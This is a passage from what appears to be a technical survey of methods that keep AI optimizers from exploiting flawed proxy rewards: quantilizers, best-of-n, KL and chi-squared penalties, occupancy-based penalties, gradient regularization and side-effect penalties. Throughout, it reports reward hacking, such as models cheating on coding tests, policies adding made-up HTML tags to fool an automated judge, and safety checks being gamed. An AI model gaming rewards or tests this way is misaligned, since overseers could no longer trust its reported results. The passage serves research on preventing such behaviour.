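The result changes if hidden losses are limited and hidden benefits are not. A maximizer can then lose at most a known amount, so the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer in between can't beat both. If neither losses nor benefits have a limit, only imitation guarantees anything. Any departure from the demonstrations makes one plan more likely and another less likely, and the demonstrators may have been relying on the hidden benefits of the now less likely plan to offset the hidden losses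 of the other.

Deleting stale branches seems to suit a quantilizer, since a wrong deletion can do a lot of damage and a deletion is unlikely to bring a huge unexpected benefit. Running a company is a harder case, because both the good and bad effects of ordinary decisions can be very large.

### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies.

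| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy objective | Intended objective | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Be far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,835 | Lean forward | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score without a bumper trick | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

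Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the demonstrations by proxy score and training a neural network to imitate the top fraction $q$. The values of $q$ were 50%, 25%, 10% and 1%, with five random seeds each. The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the intended objective in all three tasks.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the 1% quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of $q$ made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The result in Video Pinball is surprising, because that is the only one of the three tasks in which the proxy could miss costs but not benefits.

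Too little data may be part of the reason. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper. In Video Pinball even the proxy score showed no clear trend as $q$ fell, so the networks had apparently not learned what made the best games good. The guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on a few examples may be far from one. The experiments are stronger evidence against maximizing a bad proxy than they are for choosing quantilizing over imitation.

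### Disasters in the reference distribution

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the reference distribution to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. A random pick is very likely safe, even if we can't be sure that any particular apple is. But if one apple in a thousand is rotten, a 1% quantilizer could pick a rotten one 10% of the time.

The guarantee is useless when bad behaviour is common. The earlier model passed its programming tests honestly 2% of the time and by cheating 8% of the time. A 10% quantilizer based on that model always passes, but it cheats in 80% of cases. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested with vague instructions went wrong in more than half of the runs in which they acted. Ten times that rate is more than 100%, so the guarantee would set no limit.

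Human behaviour may be a safer reference, but the agent then needs a model of it. Errors in that model matter most for rare plans. If people would choose a plan one time in a million and the model's estimate is one in a thousand, a 1% quantilizer could choose it one time in ten.

A parent commenting on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* raised a related worry. Their children earn points for trying new foods, and argue that a trivial change to an old food makes it new. The parent asked whether a superintelligence could likewise fill the top 10% with thousands of variants of one dangerous plan. It could if every plan on the list counted equally, but not if the plans are samples from a model of human behaviour, because splitting a plan into a thousand variants doesn't make people any more likely to choose it.

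A satisficer might also delegate, meeting its target by building a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the reference distribution. That is harder to assume now than it was in 2015, because people routinely hand whole tasks to AI agents. *Embedded Agency* adds that quantilizers seem unlikely to "tile", meaning to choose successors that work the same way they do.

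### Ordinary steps, extraordinary plans

The guarantee covers a single choice. If an agent quantilizes at each of 100 steps with $q = 10\%$, a sequence of actions can become up to $10^{100}$ times as likely as under the base distribution, a bound that rules out practically nothing. An agent that writes a program one word at a time could pick a common word every time and still produce a program that no person would have written. Keeping the overall factor at 10 would require $q = 10^{-1/100}$, or about 97.7%, at each step, so the agent could avoid only the lowest-scoring 2.3% of its options each time.

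One remedy is to quantilize once, over complete plans, which restores the original bound. But if the agent has to react to events, a complete plan includes a response to everything that might happen, and it is hard to estimate how likely people are to follow such a plan.

Another remedy is to assume that the hidden cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each step. Over 100 unrelated choices, the expected cost of each is then at most ten times its reference value, so the expected total is also at most ten times its reference value. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends this approach to settings where actions affect later situations. It gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time, so the problem isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The assumption is strong, though, because it excludes cases like the dangerous program, where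 the harm comes from combining words that are each harmless on their own.

### A few bits of choice

A quantilizer also resembles a maximizer that can send only very short messages. In a long list of plans drawn at random from the reference distribution, about one in every $1/q$ belongs to the top fraction $q$. A maximizer that can only name a position on the list therefore needs roughly $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to point to one of these plans, or 3.3 bits for $q = 10\%$ and 20 bits for $q = 10^{-6}$. On this argument, doubts about whether restricting a powerful system's output would make it safe also apply to quantilizing.

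How worrying this is depends on the list. If the list comes from human behaviour, 3.3 bits can select among only ten things that a person might have done. If it consists of short computer programs, a few dozen bits might be enough to specify one that builds a maximizer. The objection is therefore mostly a reason to choose the reference distribution carefully.

A safe quantilizer can achieve little on hard problems. If people would find a solution once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer needs a $q$ of around one in a trillion to find it reliably, and the guarantee then allows the hidden cost to grow a trillionfold. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to perform significantly worse than ordinary agents, because they restrict planning everywhere instead of only where it is dangerous. It doesn't expect them to be a cost-effective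 safety measure. Jeremy Gillen has proposed choosing $q$ according to how far the proxy can be trusted, which might reduce the loss of performance.

### Best-of-n as a practical relative

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Running one is easier, and a commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* suggests sampling from a trusted language model, using a reward model to estimate the cutoff score, and then drawing answers until one exceeds the cutoff.

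Best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the top-scoring of $n$ answers, is simpler still, and developers already use it widely. A plan's chance of appearing among $n$ samples is at most $n$ times its reference probability, so best-of-$n$ has the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. In the complaints example, best-of-10 takes down the form 0.1% of the time, just like the 10% quantilizer. But all ten samples are the ordinary plan 35% of the time, so its average proxy score is 1.66, compared with 2.01 for the quantilizer.

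Best-of-$n$ stays closer to the reference in KL divergence than a comparable quantilizer does. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper limit of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ on the divergence of best-of-$n$, which is 1.4 for $n = 10$. The corresponding limit for a 10% quantilizer is $\ln 10$, or 2.3.

The cap also explains why drawing more samples eventually does harm. Suppose a reward model has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary answers. Since best-of-$N$ makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely, the mean squared error on the answers it selects is at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and the typical error is at most $\sqrt{N}\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the typical error is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1, the full range of rewards, for 10,000. Huang, Block and colleagues prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best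 of Them?* (2025) that in some problems the loss does grow this way, up to logarithmic factors.

Huang and colleagues call best-of-$N$ a weak regularizer because the number of samples determines both how hard the agent searches and how far it can stray. Their own method has a separate setting for regularization, based on chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios. Its guaranteed limit on the loss does not get worse as $N$ grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$N$ rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while the accuracy of their method did not decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also finds an advantage in pessimism, proving that for Gaussian rewards, selecting answers by a suitably pessimistic estimate can strictly improve on best-of-$n$.

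The true reward can fall and then rise again as $n$ grows, so developers who stop at the first sign of decline may miss a later improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the true reward has at most one turning point as long as it is bounded and never negative, but this is too general. Suppose answers are wrong below the 90th percentile of the proxy score, correct from the 90th to the 99th, cheats from the 99th to the 99.9th, and correct again above that. Best-of-$n$ then succeeds 72% of the time with 20 samples, 32% with 200 and 99% with 5,000. The answers to Gao and colleagues' riddle followed the same pattern, changing from a sponge to a tornado to a pothole. A single peak may well be typical, but it requires a simpler relationship between the proxy and the true reward.

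### Choosing robot actions with an imperfect simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-$N$ on simulated robots that handle objects near obstacles and human hands. A fixed policy generated up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator scored each for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects, and ran 60 tasks ten times each.

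Overall, searching among 75 candidates still helped a little. The share of runs that the robot completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0%, and safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. When the simulator was accurate, the figures were 49.8% and 4.5%. But some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. However, Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed a strong effect, and each figure comes from only ten runs.

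Filtering out dangerous actions first did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues also tested a rule that considered only candidates the simulator predicted to be safe and took the one that made the most progress. On the same saved decisions, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls it *safety hacking* when the chosen output passes the safety check but is actually unsafe. A safety check is another proxy, and a larger search is more likely to find its mistakes.

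Softer selection helped somewhat. Khattar and colleagues drew a candidate at random, with probability rising exponentially with its score, instead of always taking the top one. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the predicted positions were noisy, safe completion rose by only about one point. With 600 runs per setting, the four-point gain could partly be luck, especially since the researchers tried several settings. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of searching, and no single setting was best for every kind of error.

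## Penalties for departing from a reference policy

Khattar and colleagues' softer rule, which drew robot actions with probability rising exponentially with their scores, is a small-scale version of the most common regularizer in language-model training. Developers reward a model for high-scoring answers and subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty is usually a KL divergence, so training maximizes

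$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(a)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward, $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ is the regularization strength.

### The policy that the penalty selects

With finitely many possible answers, we can write down the best policy exactly. Multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(a)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

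$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + \beta \log Z$, and substitute it into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) instead proves uniqueness from the strict concavity of the objective.

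The penalized problem therefore meets all three of Hadamard's conditions, including continuity. Without the penalty, the agent in the earlier example abandoned a software update for the billing system when one score rose by 0.02. With the penalty, if both plans are equally likely under the reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the agent initially chooses the update with probability 50.25% and the other plan with probability 49.75%, and the rise in score only swaps these probabilities.

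A stable choice can still be bad. In the complaints example, staff answer complaints one by one (score 1), fix the underlying fault (score 2) or, very rarely, take down the complaints form (score 10, with a hidden harm of 100). The KL penalty gives the following results.

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Average proxy score | Average after hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation) | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.09 |
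| 5 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.06% | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 83.8% | 15.3% | 0.8% | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 13.7% | 40.9% | 4.82 | −36.1 |

As $\beta$ falls, the exploit's weight grows as $e^{10/\beta}$, while the good plan's grows only as $e^{2/\beta}$. After the hidden cost, no value of $\beta$ beats imitation by more than 0.0001. The 10% quantilizer scored 1.91. At a $\beta$ of about 3.9, the policy chooses the exploit 0.1% of the time, as the quantilizer did, but it chooses the good plan only 12.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the quantilizer.

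### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' theorem. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats $\pi_0$ as the prior and $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ as the evidence the reward provides about each answer, which makes $\pi^*$ the posterior. Training then approximates this posterior as closely as the network allows.

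This view explains why a penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single highest-scoring text. A model trained that way on a flawless measure of humour would tell the same joke every time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and note that better rewards or more thorough exploration wouldn't prevent it. The posterior keeps some of the variety in the reference model.

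They also note that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern their account did not yet explain. For the ideal policy, at least, the pattern follows from the formula if rewards under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying this Gaussian by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts its mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and produces a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. The gain in reward is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

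The Bayesian reading is harder to defend when the reward is only a proxy. At $\beta = 1$, a score of 10 counts as $e^9$, or about 8,100, times stronger evidence than a score of 1. Someone who knew how the company measured complaints would not treat a large drop in the complaint count as evidence that strong. The resulting posterior can therefore be poorly calibrated, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$.

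Early experiments also raised doubts about how much the penalty contributes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recounts a finding by Gao and colleagues that, at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, an explicit penalty gave more proxy reward than stopping training early, but no more true reward.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The complaints form is a single exploit with a score of 10, whereas *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a KL penalty achieves when scores have no upper limit. The paper writes the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, the true value plus an error. The penalty's effect depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as a Gaussian is.

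Suppose that errors give ordinary answers a chance of $t^{-3}$ of scoring above $t$. A policy could copy the reference policy except that, one time in 100,000, it gives an answer scoring above a million. This adds more than 10 to the average score. The reference policy gives such answers with probability $10^{-18}$, so the KL divergence is about

$$10^{-5} \times \ln\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-18}} \approx 0.0003.$$

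The general argument is the same. Suppose the reference policy scores above $t$ with probability $\bar F(t)$, and a new policy raises that probability to $c/t$. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, and the KL divergence is at most about $-\frac{c}{t}\ln \bar F(t)$. With heavy tails, $-\ln \bar F(t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. Since $c$ can be any number, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence. With a light tail such as $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, the same change produces a divergence of about $c$, so raising the average score by 10 requires about 10 nats.

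The new policy is no better than the old one, because it does the same thing 99.999% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that if the true value is light-tailed and the KL divergence is tiny, the average true value can change only slightly.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because $Z$ is then infinite for every $\beta$. No best policy exists, so the penalty does not restore even the first of Hadamard's conditions. Training need not end in catastrophe, however. As Kwa and colleagues say, the useless policies are only one family among those that score very well, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

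The result is much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ then splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so the policy favours high true values exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. For example, if $V$ and $X$ are both Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average true value is $1/\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles it. The average error grows just as fast and accounts for half of the KL divergence, but it does not reduce the true value.

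Independence is a demanding assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that an apparently reasonable weaker one isn't enough. In their example, true quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of average have large Gaussian errors, and all others have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet if we keep only answers scoring above some threshold and raise the threshold, nearly all the survivors are middling answers with lucky errors. Their average quality never gets beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the threshold favours the best of the middling answers, so the limit is 1.)

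To find out which case applied in practice, they examined two reward models of the time, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly Gaussian, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13 nats.

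These models are now old, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Still, the result helps clarify why true scores fell in Gao and colleagues' earlier experiments even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true value were not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on flawed rewards worked as well as it did.

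Capping the reward prevents the infinite case but can introduce other errors. A trading agent would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one if the cap gave both the same reward. Bounded scores also aren't enough for safety, since a score of 10 made the exploit common at $\beta = 1$ in the complaints example.

### Penalizing large probability ratios

KL divergence misses the heavy-tailed trick because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm of even $10^{13}$ is only 30. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

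$$\chi^2(\pi, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\right] - 1 .$$

The policy that scores above a million one time in 100,000 has a KL divergence of 0.0003 and a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

The $\chi^2$ divergence also limits how far a new policy can move an average. If a quantity has standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that its average can change by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The bound holds even if the quantity has heavy tails, provided that $\sigma$ is finite.

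Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, place both measures on one scale, the *Rényi divergences*. Order 1 is KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer limits. They prove that penalties of order above 1 keep the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL penalty can fail. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the proxy more closely in line with a stronger "gold" reward model.

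In the complaints example, a chi-squared penalty achieves an average of at most 1.18 after the hidden cost. This is better than the KL penalty's 1.09 but far below the quantilizer's 1.91, which matches the order of the three on this scale.

### Proxies that hold up only for ordinary behaviour

A chi-squared penalty limits how much any average can change, but to know whether the true reward will rise, a developer also needs some connection between the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) suggest in *Correlated Proxies* that people choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the situations they have in mind. In their traffic example, the goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. A policy that controlled a few self-driving cars and maximized average speed used them to block the on-ramps,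 so that cars already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited.

A proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if the correlation between them is $r > 0$ over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The definition doesn't limit how wrong the proxy can be elsewhere.

From this, a guarantee follows in a few lines. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. We can then write

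$$\text{proxy} = r \times \text{true} + \sqrt{1-r^2} \times \text{noise},$$

where the noise also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Under a new policy, let $p$ and $t$ be the averages of the proxy and true rewards. The average of the noise can't exceed $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the inequality above, so

$$t \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right).$$

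If the right side is positive, the new policy is better than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies to maximize the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The penalty is weaker when the proxy tracks the true reward more closely.

The guarantee depends on $r$, which rare disasters can make hard to estimate. In the complaints example, the true correlation is only 0.03, because the exploit accounts for most of the variation in true value. But someone who checked 1,000 ordinary plans would have a 90% chance of seeing no exploit. The proxy and true values would then be identical across the sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty would be zero.

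### Penalizing where a policy goes

For a policy that acts repeatedly, the bound compares *occupancy measures*. A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} w_t \Pr(\text{situation } s \text{ and action } a \text{ at step } t), \qquad w_t = (1-\gamma)\gamma^t.$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1, and the probabilities are those that result from following $\pi$.

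The usual KL penalty compares action probabilities one situation at a time, which can miss a gradual drift. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated insulin pump whose proxy reward counts the cost of treatment. One policy gives only slightly less insulin at each moment than the reference policy would, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancy measures detects this drift because the policy spends its time in situations that the reference policy rarely enters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in general almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two comparisons are the same.

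Measuring occupancy is harder than comparing action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from the reference policy's, and used its output to estimate the probability ratio. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, a robot that waters tomatoes, and a language model. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, using the best penalty weight for each method.

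| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

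Every policy trained without a penalty ended up worse than the reference policy. Most of the improvement over the usual penalty came from measuring occupancy, not from replacing KL with chi-squared. On the insulin task, a KL penalty on occupancy scored −48.9, nearly as good as a chi-squared penalty on occupancy, while a chi-squared penalty on actions scored −74.8. The language model's gain from chi-squared was small compared with the variation between seeds.

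These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers used the true reward to choose each weight. A developer who has only a proxy reward can't do that. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes small test environments where often no weight would have worked.

### Deriving the penalty from the worst case

The bound above holds for any true reward with correlation $r$, but it isn't the best possible. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is $r$ and look for the policy whose worst result across them is best. The cautious robot in Lavaland planned similarly, but against a sample of rewards instead of the whole set.

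They solve the inner problem with Lagrange multipliers, though a geometric argument gives the same answer. This time, split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a part that doesn't:

$$\text{true} = r \times \text{proxy} + \sqrt{1-r^2} \times \text{rest}.$$

An adversary can choose the rest freely, as long as it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy.

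The new policy makes some situations more common and others rarer. We can treat this pattern of changes as an arrow of length $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Its component along the proxy has length $p$, the policy's average proxy reward. Since the rest is uncorrelated with the proxy, that component can't affect its average. By Pythagoras, what remains of the arrow has length $\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$, and the adversary does the most damage by choosing a rest that points in exactly the opposite direction. The worst possible true reward is therefore

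$$r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}.$$

Dividing by $r$ leaves the proxy reward minus a penalty with weight $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$. The weight is 0.48 when $r = 0.9$, 3.2 when $r = 0.3$, and 9.9 when $r = 0.1$. Laidlaw and colleagues' weight never exceeds 1 in the same units.

Suppose a policy raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation and has a chi-squared divergence of 2. If $r = 0.9$, Liu and colleagues' formula guarantees a gain of 0.46 standard deviations in true reward, and the earlier bound guarantees 0.43. If $r = 0.5$, the guarantees are −0.37 and −0.45. Both reach zero at $r = 0.71$ because, for any policy that raises the proxy reward, each formula is positive exactly when $p^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. Liu and colleagues' formula therefore doesn't certify any additional policies as safe improvements, but it ranks policies by the gain in true reward they can guarantee.

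One can defend the penalty in Tikhonov's method as a prior or as protection against errors. Here the second defence is exact, because the penalty equals the loss from the worst error. This defence doesn't require the reference policy to be nearly optimal, but it does assume that the true reward has correlation $r$ with the proxy and that the new policy enters only situations the reference policy also enters. In any other situation, the correlation places no limit on the adversary, and the worst case is arbitrarily bad.

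Liu and colleagues found that this second condition could fail in practice. The network that estimated occupancy in the earlier method had received too little training, and some policies still entered situations the reference policy had not visited. Training the network more thoroughly reduced these visits.

In experiments, the new objective greatly improved the worst case in most tasks. In the insulin task with $r = 0.9$, the worst true reward was 1.7 standard deviations below the reference policy's, compared with 255 for the earlier method at a matching setting. In the traffic task with $r = 0.3$, the figures were 268 and about 51,000. In the tomato-watering task, however, the earlier method with a better-trained network did slightly better.

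Even the improved figures are negative, so none of them guarantees that the policy is better than the reference policy. On the true reward, the new policies did beat the reference in all five tasks. They also did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method on the pandemic task (−11.0 against −12.8) and slightly better on insulin. But they did worse on traffic (−750 against −666), tomatoes (8.2 against 9.1) and the language model (16.3 against 16.5), so protecting against the worst reward can lower performance on the true one.

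Knowing more about the true reward reduces that drawback. Liu and colleagues tested a version that assumes the true reward is a nonnegative weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the strictness of restrictions, which leaves the adversary fewer rewards to choose from. This version reached −9.9 on the pandemic task, and −675 on traffic, close to the earlier method's result.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) applies worst-case reasoning to single answers. It starts with a range of plausible rewards for each answer and lets an adversary shift the probabilities towards the low ones, subject to a KL divergence penalty. If the plausible rewards are Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the answer's reward becomes $m - v/(2\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the adversary weaker. With $\beta = 2$, an answer with a mean of 10 and a variance of 16 gets a reward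 of 6, so it ranks below an answer whose reward is known to be 7. This method penalizes uncertainty about the reward directly, so an unusual answer isn't penalized if its reward is clear.

### Looking for flat regions

Staying near a reference policy also limits what a model can learn, and some developers have dropped the KL penalty when fixed rules provide the reward, for instance by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a preference that needs no reference point. They subtract a penalty for how steeply the average proxy reward $J$ changes as the model's parameters $\phi$ change:

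$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\phi}[r(a)] - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2 .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the regularization strength, not a discount factor. The penalty steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward and towards broad, flat regions, where similar answers tend to get similar scores. If true quality doesn't change abruptly between similar answers, a sharp jump in the proxy must be an error. An automatic judge would produce such a jump if it gave a wrong answer top marks because of some odd brackets.

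The mathematical version of this argument assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it doesn't strictly apply to text. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tested the connection in training runs and found that the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own answers as the gradient shrank.

They first saw this with *reference resets*, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. Each reset multiplies the ideal policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so the ideal policy after $i$ rounds is the same as if $\beta$ had been $i$ times smaller from the start. Yet no fixed $\beta$ they tried performed as well as the resets. With a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a human-written one from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a larger reward model. The formula describes only the policy that training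 would eventually reach, so it can't explain a difference that comes from how training gets there.

The explicit gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in every reported comparison. The first two rows below show how often a judge preferred the model's answers to reference answers, and the others show accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Model size and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
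|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, reward model | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion, reward model | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.5 billion, language-model judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion, language-model judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5 billion, fixed rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5 billion, fixed rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

When a language model scored the answers and there was no penalty, the policies learned to produce excessive brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge wrongly rewarded. When fixed rules scored the answers, the KL penalty gave worse results than no penalty, presumably because the rules were accurate and the penalty mainly slowed learning. The gradient penalty more than doubles the time for each parameter update, but generating answers takes so much longer that total time increases by about 1%.

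All of these models are small by current standards. The method also relies on errors being sharp, much as penalizing the slope of an image relies on the true picture being smooth. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong, though they didn't observe this. Such regions may well exist in coding tasks. If an agent can edit the test file, many slightly different edits earn full marks, so small changes in its behaviour would leave the reward high.

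## Penalties for side effects

A KL penalty measures how unusual an agent's actions are, but an ordinary action can still do lasting damage. Programmers often delete branches, and the command looks the same when the branch holds the only copy of a colleague's work from the past week. An *impact penalty* depends on results instead. It is a term added to an agent's objective that penalizes the agent for changing its surroundings, or what can be achieved in them, beyond what the task requires.

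Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the penalized reward at each step as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and $\beta$ is the regularization strength. The baseline does the job that the reference point $x_0$ does in Tikhonov's formula.

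A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room does something irreversible, and so does one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. A strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid both. With a penalty of the right strength, the robot walks around the vase, because breaking it would save only a few seconds, but still breaks the eggs, because it can't make the omelette otherwise.

### Choosing a baseline

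The instruction "Change the world as little as possible" is incomplete because the world also changes by itself. An agent that tried to keep everything as it found it would have to prevent even changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands.

Using the starting state as the baseline can give an agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a robot crosses a restaurant where a conveyor belt is carrying a dish of sushi to a customer. The robot can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the belt. But once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the robot can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Robots with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone.

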